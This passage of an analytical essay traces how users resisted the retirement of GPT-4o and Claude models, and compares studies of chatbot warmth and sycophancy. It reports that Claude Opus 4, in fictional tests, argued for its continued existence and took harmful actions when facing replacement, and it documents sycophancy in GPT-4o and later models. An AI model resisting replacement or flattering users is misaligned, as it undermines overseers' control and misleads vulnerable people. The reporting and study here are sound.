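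The fourth link also partly appears here. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and announced no plan to bring it back, so the model would probably have stayed unavailable without the protest. By the company's own test, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement, GPT-5. Paying users, who were a minority, therefore regained the option of a model with behaviour that the Model Spec rules out. However, OpenAI hadn't given sycophancy as its reason for removing GPT-4o, and people on the free plan had to stay with the less sycophantic GPT-5.

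### A warmer GPT-5, within limits

OpenAI also began to change GPT-5 itself. Turley said the company was working to give it some of GPT-4o's warmth, and Altman promised a personality that most users would find less annoying than GPT-4o's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company added touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said these were not flattery and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Whether "Good question" is flattery depends on how often ChatGPT says it about ordinary questions. Some users disliked this change too. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* quotes an interview in which Turley said that people with strong opinions were polarised between the two models.

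In other respects OpenAI became stricter. In September it began routing sensitive conversations to other models, and in a Reddit Q&A in November, staff said this would continue. According to thezvi's summary in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, they admitted that the system was often triggered unnecessarily but preferred that to missing people in danger. They also said GPT-4o was too psychologically risky to keep in its old form. The session drew about 1,100 comments, many hostile.

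On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company consulted more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI continued safety training despite public anger in August, making the chatbot more careful in conversations the company considered risky while also making it friendlier in ordinary ones.

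### Code Orange

Later that month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions. He said adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and users would have more say over its personality.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to employees. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says publicly that it wants "healthy engagement" and that people coming back is a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

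The memo is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's managers linked the chatbot's new manner to its commercial results, but it doesn't show that they wanted to restore flattery. A company can also seek more daily users through speed, better search or new features, and Google's Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in the app store after the launch of a popular image generator. A target for daily users also doesn't depend on attachment to GPT-4o, since new users count towards it as much as long-time users do.

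### GPT-5.1

On November 12, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, whose main chat model, Instant, was "warmer by default". The company says in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that it had heard from users that AI should be enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. In one of its side-by-side examples, a user asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 starts with a list of quick exercises, while GPT-5.1 starts with "I've got you, Ron" and says that feeling stressed is normal.

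Another pair of replies comes from the slower reasoning versions of the two models. A user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. Both models say no and offer praise. GPT-5 calls the user "competent, not clumsy". GPT-5.1 says that small imperfections make people more likable and that carrying on was "resilience". thezvi considers GPT-5.1's additions flattery and prefers GPT-5's reply. Among the users thezvi quotes, one complained that sycophancy had returned, while another found that the model now obeyed an instruction not to act as an echo chamber.

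OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives a more systematic comparison. It reports safety tests on deliberately difficult conversations, many of which already contain bad replies from earlier models. One test covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the other users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The table gives the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules.

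| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-5.1 Instant performed much better than the August model but worse than the model it replaced, failing about four times as often on emotional reliance and twice as often on mental health. OpenAI called both regressions slight and released the model while it investigated further. Early measurements from real conversations also suggested a decline on emotional reliance but a small improvement on mental health, both with low confidence.

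The warmer tone may have contributed to the worse scores, since warmth training made models less reliable in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. But GPT-5.1 Instant also had a new way of deciding when to reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Willison complains that OpenAI reveals very little about what these tests contain. The same August model failed 49% of the emotional-reliance test in October's addendum but 31% in November's, perhaps because OpenAI had revised the test. The November addendum includes no sycophancy score, so it doesn't show whether flattery increased along with warmth.

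### Whether OpenAI acted against its own judgement

One reading of these events is that OpenAI knew what a better chatbot was like, built it, and retreated when users objected and growth figures worsened. The timing fits this reading. The company restored GPT-4o within a week of the protest, told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting, and released a warmer model the next month even though it did worse on two of the company's own safety tests.

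In December, Altman told staff to delay other projects and concentrate on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner and colleagues report that his memo called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Such signals were again a priority, eight months after one based on user feedback had helped to produce HH. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2.

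On the other reading, OpenAI decided that it had overcorrected. Under its Model Spec, warmth is desirable, so a model could be too cold by the company's own standard. In August, Altman already wanted a version warmer than GPT-5 but less annoying than GPT-4o, rather than a return to GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI had greatly improved GPT-5's handling of distress before it released GPT-5.1. It also kept the unpopular routing system, which a company that simply did what its loudest users asked would have dropped first. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of training on user signals. A spokeswoman told them that the company balances user feedback with expert review.

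For warmth, the second reading fits the evidence better, because OpenAI never called a friendly tone a fault. The first reading is more convincing about what OpenAI was willing to risk. In a release it promoted as more enjoyable, OpenAI accepted a probable decline in how the model handled emotional reliance, a problem it had worked on for months. The decline was small compared with the improvement since August, and nobody outside the company knows whether a less warm GPT-5.1 would have scored better.

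The two readings are also hard to separate because OpenAI treats returning users as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. If people return less often to a cooler model, the company's managers can sincerely conclude that the model is worse, without overruling any standard. Internal records from before the August protest would help, particularly any target for GPT-5's warmth. If OpenAI had aimed for the tone it released and changed its mind only after the complaints, user pressure would be the more likely cause. If testers had already called the model too cold, the company may just have been fixing a mistake.

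Even clear evidence of pressure wouldn't show that habit caused it. To check that, OpenAI could compare how GPT-5.1 affected retention among long-standing GPT-4o users and among people who joined after August.

### What selectable personalities change

GPT-5.1 came with eight styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Some users could also try separate settings for warmth, brevity and emojis. OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities in April, when the complaint was too much flattery, so these options weren't simply a concession to the August protesters.

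The settings are a sensible answer to differences of taste. In the earlier invented example, a developer thought 4 was the right level of warmth, but users were accustomed to 8. With an adjustable setting, people who miss the old level can choose 8 while everyone else gets 4. The settings also apply across models, so users can keep a preferred tone when the next release arrives and have less reason to object to losing the old model. That should make it easier for a company to correct its default.

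Letting users adjust a chatbot's behaviour doesn't help if the developer believes that a setting is bad for the people who choose it. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea. She says that where to draw the line is one of the central questions her company debates. Users can choose a tone, but OpenAI still has to decide how agreeable the chatbot may be, and people who want more agreement can still object to the limit.

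Giving users this choice also passes some of the risk to them. People who are lonely or easily led may be the most likely to pick a very warm chatbot, though OpenAI has published no figures on who chooses what. If warmer chatbots are also more sycophantic, as several experiments suggest, these users will get more sycophancy without having asked for it. ChatGPT can also offer to update a user's settings when they repeatedly ask for a certain tone, so a passing preference may become permanent.

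OpenAI made the default manner warmer, though it could have kept GPT-5's cooler one and directed people who wanted warmth to the new Friendly setting. Most people never change the default.

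## What happened when developers retired models users wanted to keep

GPT-4o remained available to paying users while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. A petition to keep it drew more than 20,000 signatures, and the #Keep4o campaign posted more in February than in any earlier month, but OpenAI still removed the model.

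After the August protest, the company had promised not to remove old models without warning. It kept that promise by giving fifteen days' notice, though a novelist halfway through a draft might not have considered that enough warning.

### Why the second retirement held

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because the newer models now offered much of what people had liked about it, and because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

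The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, but OpenAI appears to have calculated the percentage from all users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even with the spring 2025 figure of 500 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people, about 25 times the number who signed the petition. The percentage also leaves out some less frequent users, since a person who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on only one day in seven.

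OpenAI had helped to lower the figure by making newer models the default, withholding GPT-4o from free users, and routing sensitive conversations to other models. Some of GPT-4o's keenest users had probably left for competitors by then. The figure shows that few people went out of their way to use the model in January, but many more may have missed having it.

OpenAI gave in to the campaign in August but not in February, probably because by then it knew more about what it stood to lose. In August, GPT-4o had been the default until the day OpenAI removed it, and nobody could be sure how many subscribers would cancel. By February, OpenAI had six months of data on who still used the model and a warmer replacement to offer them. The volume of complaint can't explain the different outcomes, because the campaign was at least as loud in February as in August.

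People may also have got used to the newer models during those six months, just as participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues got used to cooler chatbots. But the share would also be low if the people who didn't adjust had cancelled, and OpenAI has published no figures on cancellations.

The retirement of GPT-4o also provides a rough test of whether users mainly objected to losing an option. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, along with GPT-5, whose retirement it had announced earlier. But the petition and the hashtag were about GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave a special explanation only for that model. Users evidently cared about something in GPT-4o beyond having another model to choose from. However, GPT-4o had far more past users than the others, so the reaction would probably have differed whatever the cause.

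### Whether OpenAI thought the model was faulty

The announcement doesn't mention any defect in GPT-4o, but *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the decision partly to the difficulty of limiting the model's potential harms. One user Jones interviewed, a single mother called Abbey, considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion. She was working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. She also credits it with helping her recover from an abusive relationship, and her family told her they could see the improvement.

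A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as roon had been blunter, writing on November 6, 2025, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." The post has since disappeared, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reproduces it. The same study reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and treats such public gestures as contributing to the dispute.

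Roon was not speaking for the company, and one post can't show how many colleagues agreed. But OpenAI said in its November Q&A that GPT-4o was too psychologically risky to keep in its old form. Together, the two statements make the period from August to February look more like lock-in than it did at first. OpenAI had removed a model, brought it back under pressure, and kept offering it to paying customers, with restrictions, after staff had described it as unsafe.

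Researchers can no longer test the version of GPT-4o that people mourned. OpenAI's announcement left the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, unchanged for the time being. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed copy still available to developers dates from November 2024, before the updates that made the model notorious for flattery. Anyone who wants to check whether the retired version wrote better stories than its successors has to rely on old transcripts.

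### What OpenAI says it carried over

OpenAI says it brought GPT-4o back in August for a subset of subscribers who needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and who preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It adds that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to a better personality, stronger support for creative ideas and more ways to customise replies.

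This is the company's clearest public statement that attachment to an old model influenced a new one. The company also had an obvious reason to make it, since telling angry customers that you listened to them is polite and good for business. The timing fits, because the warmer GPT-5.1 came out three months after the protest. But the statement doesn't show how much weight the feedback had compared with ratings, A/B tests and competition from Google.

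The people who gave that feedback were unusual because they paid for ChatGPT and disliked GPT-5 enough to complain or switch back. If their taste shaped GPT-5.1's default manner, it affected hundreds of millions of people who had never asked for GPT-4o. An early behaviour can therefore spread further after a protest than if OpenAI had kept the old model available.

The transfer was incomplete, at least for the most attached users. Four people with AI companions told Jones that the newer models communicate differently, and some of the four were grieving.

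### Anthropic's promises about old models

Anthropic, by contrast, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

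Anthropic tried interviewing Claude Sonnet 3.6 about its retirement. Its answers were mostly neutral but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

Anthropic accepts that retiring a model has downsides even when the next one is more capable. Some users find the old model especially useful or compelling, and researchers lose the chance to study it. The company also says that models might have interests of their own, though it calls this its most speculative concern.

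Anthropic's remaining concern about retiring models is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when a scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements, along with training, will make such behaviour less likely. If models ever seriously resisted replacement outside tests, developers would face a second obstacle, separate from users' resistance.

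Anthropic weighs all this against the cost of keeping models available, which it says grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Little-used models are particularly wasteful. If a model needs ten servers just to be available, and ten servers could handle 1% of all users, then a model that only 0.1% of people choose occupies ten times the hardware they need. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* doubted the argument, pointing out that OpenAI had something like a hundred models in its API. Anthropic soon made an exception, which suggests that the cost doesn't rule out keeping some models available.

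### The exception for Claude Opus 3

Anthropic told developers on June 30, 2025 that it would retire Claude Opus 3, and did so on January 5, 2026, but kept the model available to all paying users of the Claude app and on the API by request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the model as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues, and says that many people inside and outside the company love it. In its retirement interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its "musings", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

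Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available is the most complete success that attached users have had, but it is a poor example of lock-in because the company admired the model too. Anthropic says Opus 3 was its most aligned model when it came out in March 2024, and praises the honesty and emotional sensitivity that people became fond of. The company also kept it as an option for paying customers, so nobody's default changed.

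### Sonnet 4.5

The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested how far the exception extended. Anthropic released the model at the end of September 2025, and within months it had a following among writers and people who used it for company, some of whom had come from ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* quotes a post whose writer was still grieving the loss of earlier models, including GPT-4o, and called Sonnet 4.5 the closest alternative.

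If many GPT-4o users moved to Anthropic in search of a similar manner, that suggests they cared about a chatbot's style as well as about one irreplaceable companion. It would also mean that one company's chatbot can create expectations that another company has to deal with. OpenAI had fewer unhappy GPT-4o users to answer in February partly because some had become Anthropic's customers. The evidence for this is a handful of posts, which don't show how common such moves were.

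Accounts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's removal from the Claude app conflict. *Anthropic to Remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 From Claude.ai Chat* (Shelar, 2026) gives the date as May 26, citing screenshots of a notice that users shared on Reddit. One of the petitions puts the announcement in mid-May, which would mean about 12 days' notice. According to the same petition, the model was removed from the web and desktop apps around March 6 without any announcement. This is hard to reconcile with a removal notice in May, but IBTimes UK reports that the model disappeared from the menu for some users while others still had it, so a glitch or a gradual change may explain the discrepancy. Anthropic's *Release notes* record the removal of Opus 4 and 4.1 from the app in January, but not the removal of Sonnet 4.5.

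The petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* had 1,195 signatures by May 11. Its writer, who has a brain injury and uses the model to organize scattered thoughts, says the issue is "functional collaboration" rather than emotional dependency. The petition asks Anthropic to respect its published dates, keep the model permanently, perhaps for an extra fee, and maintain API access. Failing that, it asks the company to release the model for others to run.

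*SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a second and much longer petition, argues that if honesty and emotional sensitivity earned Opus 3 a reprieve, Sonnet 4.5 deserves one too. Anthropic had tried to head off this argument by stating that it was not committing to do the same for every model. But keeping Opus 3 still changed what users thought a company might do for them, so an exception made to please people can make the next retirement harder.

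The second petition also accuses Anthropic of breaking its promise of 60 days' notice. That promise appears in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives dates for the API and other developer services but not for the Claude app. On the API, Anthropic did what it had said it would. In October 2025 it had listed September 29, 2026 as the earliest date it might retire the model. It sent notice on September 30 and retired the model on November 30, 61 days later. The petitioners therefore got the dates they asked for, which Anthropic had already promised, but not permanent access. The release notes up to mid-November have no entry for the model's return to the app.

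Anthropic similarly removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from the app in January 2026 and from the API in June and August. Software developers, whose programs would stop working, got a fixed notice period and several more months of access. The people most likely to be attached to a model's manner mostly use the app, where Anthropic has made no equivalent promise.

*SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* also cites a December 2025 test of how often Anthropic's models corrected course after a conversation had turned sycophantic. The rate was 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. According to the petition, Anthropic attributed the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and had reduced Opus 4.5's tendency to push back because users found it excessive.

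The petitioner takes this as proof that the test penalises the warmth people value. It could equally show a developer accepting more sycophancy because disagreement is unpopular, which is close to the fourth link of the claim. But Anthropic may also have judged that the pushback had become tiresome and unhelpful by its own standards. People can dislike constant contradiction the first time they use a model, so the change may have had nothing to do with what they were used to.

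*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, makes a similar plea for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One reply directed the writer to a feedback form. A single post can't show how many people shared the complaint, so comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful.

| Retirement | Notice | Share still using it | Reaction | Developer's response | Carried into successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
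| GPT-4o, ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | 0.1% of users each day | Petition with over 20,000 signatures; peak in #Keep4o posts | No reversal | Warmer personality, creative help and tone settings, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | 189 days | Not published | Affection among users, researchers and staff | Kept for paying users, and on the API by request | Nothing that Anthropic has specified |
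| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude app, May 2026 | Apparently about 12 days | Not published | At least two petitions, one with 1,195 signatures by May 11 | Removed | General advice on recreating an old model's manner |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, API, November 2026 | 61 days | Not published | The May petitions had asked for continued access | Retired | Nothing specified; Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 |

The retirements described above are the ones people noticed and protested, so they make retiring a model look harder than it usually is. Anthropic retired eight models from its API between January and November 2026, and kept only Opus 3 available as an exception.

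### Rebuilding the old manner by hand

Users can try to recover a manner they liked without waiting for a company to restore it. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests that they turn on memory, let Claude search their old chats, and write instructions about tone. If they can't describe what they miss, they can ask Claude to read the conversations they most enjoyed and write the instructions for them.

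Like ChatGPT's tone settings, such instructions should make retirements easier, but they can also preserve a retired model's faults. Someone whose favourite conversations were full of praise may end up with instructions to keep praising, and the new model will probably follow them to some extent, even though the developer has corrected that fault in its default behaviour.

The same page advises readers to keep in mind that Anthropic has typically begun to phase out its models about a year after release. Knowing this should make a retirement less upsetting if, as Kőszegi and Rabin argue, people measure losses against what they expected. The Sonnet 4.5 petitions show the limits of this, since their writers knew about the schedule and still objected to it.

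### Pressure from courts and legislatures

While protesters were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, other people were suing the company over what the model had said to them or their relatives. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed their case in August 2025. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) presents it as the case that will bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

Seven more suits followed in California on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that logs incidents at AI companies, lists these suits and the Raine case as ongoing.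 It also lists a suit that eight US states brought against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, over harm to children.

More families and users have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

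These are allegations, and a court may find that other causes mattered more. They can still change what a company does, because each one makes it harder to defend keeping the same model available. In the invented example of a developer choosing a level of warmth, the developer's ideal was 4, but users' anger made it stop at 6. If each point of warmth also adds 2 to the expected legal costs, the developer goes down to 5. At 4 per point, the legal risk cancels out the anger and the developer goes down to 4.

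It is uncertain whether this happened with GPT-4o. The lawsuits came before the decision to retire it, and the report of harms that were hard to limit fits the idea that the lawsuits played a part. The ordinary explanation, that hardly anyone used the model, is also plausible.

Legislators have been more cautious than the plaintiffs. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from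 producing sexually explicit images for them. People injured by a violation can sue.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It also requires regular reminders, for adults as well as children, that the companion isn't human.

Neither law forbids flattery or limits how warm a chatbot may be, so the laws put much less pressure on companies to reduce sycophancy than the lawsuits do. Both the laws and the lawsuits also encourage companies to treat users differently by age. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that it had introduced age prediction in most markets and was still working on a version of ChatGPT that would give adults more freedom. Teenagers will probably get a stricter chatbot, and everyone else a more permissive one.

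### A delay of about six months

There is no recorded example of lasting lock-in, if that means users can keep a model in service against its developer's wishes. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and user protest delayed its permanent removal by 190 days. Sonnet 4.5's users did not get a similar delay in the app, and Opus 3 remained available because Anthropic wanted to keep it.

A six-month delay can still matter, because paying customers could keep using a model that did much worse than its replacement on OpenAI's own test of sycophancy, and retiring it later would not undo any harm it did in that time. But six months is short compared with the decades QWERTY has lasted, and the delay seems to have made the eventual retirement easier.

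There is better evidence that GPT-4o's manner persisted after the model was retired. OpenAI says it built some of what people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it kept the settings for warmth and enthusiasm that GPT-4o had created demand for. But the qualities OpenAI says it preserved, personality and creative support, are ones it has never regarded as mistakes.

Luka restored Replika's old behaviour only for people who were used to it, but OpenAI made GPT-5.1 warmer for everyone, including people using ChatGPT for the first time. Habit is therefore not the obvious reason for keeping such behaviour.

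## Have the early behaviours persisted in later models?

Protests and retirements show what companies did with particular models, but not whether sycophancy, warmth and needless refusals persisted in later ones. Testing that requires asking old and new models the same questions and comparing their answers. It also requires a standard for what counts as a fault, and the standard used here is the developer's own.

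### What the developers say they want

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. Anthropic published Claude's Constitution in January 2026. The two documents largely agree on the behaviours at issue here.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Avoid it by default | Don't flatter or be sycophantic |
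| Reliance | Since October 2025, avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot | Support people who lean on Claude, while caring that they have other support |
| Engagement | Aim for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them | Be engaging only as a trusted friend is |
| Needless refusal | Assume good intentions; since September 2025, prefer safe completions | Don't refuse over unlikely harms or lecture people who haven't asked for ethical advice |

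The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion. For example, if someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first making them justify the venture.

OpenAI's Spec lets users and developers override its default against sycophancy, so a model that gives a poem only praise because the poet asked for that isn't necessarily violating the Spec. But the rule on reliance has the highest level of authority, so no one can override it in a conversation.

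OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the April 2025 update violated that rule, so the usual delay can't explain sycophancy in a 2026 model.

OpenAI also says that when training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, it may change either the behaviour or the Spec. A company under pressure from users could therefore rewrite a rule so that a fault no longer counts as one. On relationships, at least, OpenAI has instead tightened its rules. It added the rule on reliance two months after the GPT-4o protest, and in August 2026 it clarified its principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

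In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible, along with results showing that its models have followed the Spec more closely over time. It attributes most of the improvement to better models and a little to judging old models by newer rules. But OpenAI reports the results by section of the Spec, and each section contains many rules, so the results don't show whether sycophancy changed.

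### Friendlier each year, but no more sycophantic

Alongside their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, including successive versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered the same 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The prompts came from the collection used to test the steering vector. That collection ranges from requests for facts to appeals for emotional support, and includes questions about how a model would respond in a given situation.

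Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). At that rate, two models released two years apart would differ by almost two points on average, a large gap on a ten-point scale. The analysis accounted for differences between individual models and prompts, but not between developers, so a changing mix of companies could explain some of the rise. GPT-4.1 may also have scored newer models as friendlier because their prose is more fluent.

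Conlon and Schwardmann looked for sycophancy instead, sending the opening messages from their experiment on economic decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the 30 tasks had two messages. In one task, for example, the user leans towards giving a stranger a substantial part of $3 in one message and little or nothing in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted how many arguments in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

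Sending a chatbot two messages with opposite views can separate sycophancy from the model's own opinion. If a chatbot always offers three reasons for generosity and two against, 60% of its arguments support a user who favours generosity and 40% support a user who opposes it, which averages 50%. An average above 50% means that the chatbot picks its arguments to suit the user. Some of this may be reasonable when the right choice depends on the user's preferences, but it is harder to defend when the task is to estimate a tax bill.

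All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year since 2024, but this change is not statistically significant (p = 0.766). These figures imply a plausible range of about −1.8 to +1.3 points a year, so a large increase is unlikely. Separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones.

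Two features of the method could hide a small trend. In 27% of cases the judge found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted those replies as neutral. They also had to switch the judge from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 for the models they added after April 2026, because Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4 from its API.

| | Kirk and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100, released 2023 to 2025 | 102, including leading models of September 2026 |
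| Prompts | 100, written to reveal relationship-seeking | 60, about economic decisions |
| What the judge scored | Humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and other signs of seeking a bond | Share of arguments that support the user's leaning |
| Trend | Up 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale | No significant change since 2024 |

The two results seem to conflict because relationship-seeking and sycophancy rose together when Kirk and colleagues steered a single model. Each unit of the steering setting λ added about 2.4 points of relationship-seeking and, on average, about 17 percentage points on a sycophancy test. A rise in relationship-seeking of 0.95 points a year corresponds to 0.4 units of λ, so if commercial models had followed the same pattern, their sycophancy should have risen by roughly 7 percentage points a year.

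But commercial developers don't use that steering vector. They can reward a friendly tone and penalise unearned agreement in the same training run, as OpenAI tried to do in 2025 when it lowered GPT-5's sycophancy score and then made GPT-5.1 warmer. The prompts also matter, because a model may have become more effusive with a lonely user while its advice on dividing $3 stayed the same. Finally, the periods only partly overlap, so some of the rise in relationship-seeking may date from 2023, when sycophancy may have been rising as well.

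So the results are compatible, and the most likely explanation is that developers have partly separated warmth from sycophancy. Nobody has confirmed this by scoring the same models for both traits on the same prompts. That test would take few resources and would show whether the friendliest models are also the most agreeable.

Every model tested is still sycophantic, but that doesn't establish users' habits as the cause. xAI and DeepSeek had no long-standing users to disappoint when they launched their chatbots, yet their models are sycophantic too, like OpenAI's. People may have brought expectations from ChatGPT, but a general liking for agreement, similar training methods, or training text written by earlier models would produce the same pattern.

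The rise in relationship-seeking is harder to explain as a leftover from early chatbots, since a leftover would stay level or fade. Loss aversion could still contribute. If users punish every reduction in warmth but accept increases, a developer that experiments with both will keep more of the increases. The drop in warmth from GPT-4o to GPT-5 shows that reductions can still happen, but OpenAI's later adjustments made the model warmer again.

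If developers are simply following user demand, relationship-seeking should have begun to level off during 2026. In the trial, people's liking peaked at a λ of about +0.5, and the typical 2025 model was equivalent to +0.28. At the pace of recent years, models would cover that distance in around seven months. If relationship-seeking keeps rising past the point where people find it off-putting, there must be another cause, perhaps training that favours first impressions.

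### Whether the newer GPT models are colder

Many GPT-4o users called its successors cold and robotic, even though chatbots have been getting friendlier. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, from March 2026, tested that complaint by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the GPT-5 family.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Every model responded to each conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account. The three most relevant are empathy, crisis detection (noticing danger and responding to it) and advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to professionals).

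| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | Not significant (p = 0.115) |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Significant (p = 0.001) |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

The two models differed much more at certain moments than their averages suggest. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection on the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. When a lonely retiree came to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. GPT-4o did better with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety against GPT-5-mini's 7.64. The older model tended to refer people to a doctor, while the newer one was more inclined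 to give advice itself.

On this evidence, OpenAI's newer models improved in a way that matters a great deal for vulnerable users, but became somewhat less careful about advice. The paper concludes that people mistook this shift for a loss of empathy. It suggests that GPT-4o's less predictable replies included rare insights that users remembered, while its failures went unnoticed. That explanation is untested, and the data give it little support. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied most of all, yet nobody campaigned to save o4-mini. The paper attributes this to how few people used o4-mini for conversation.

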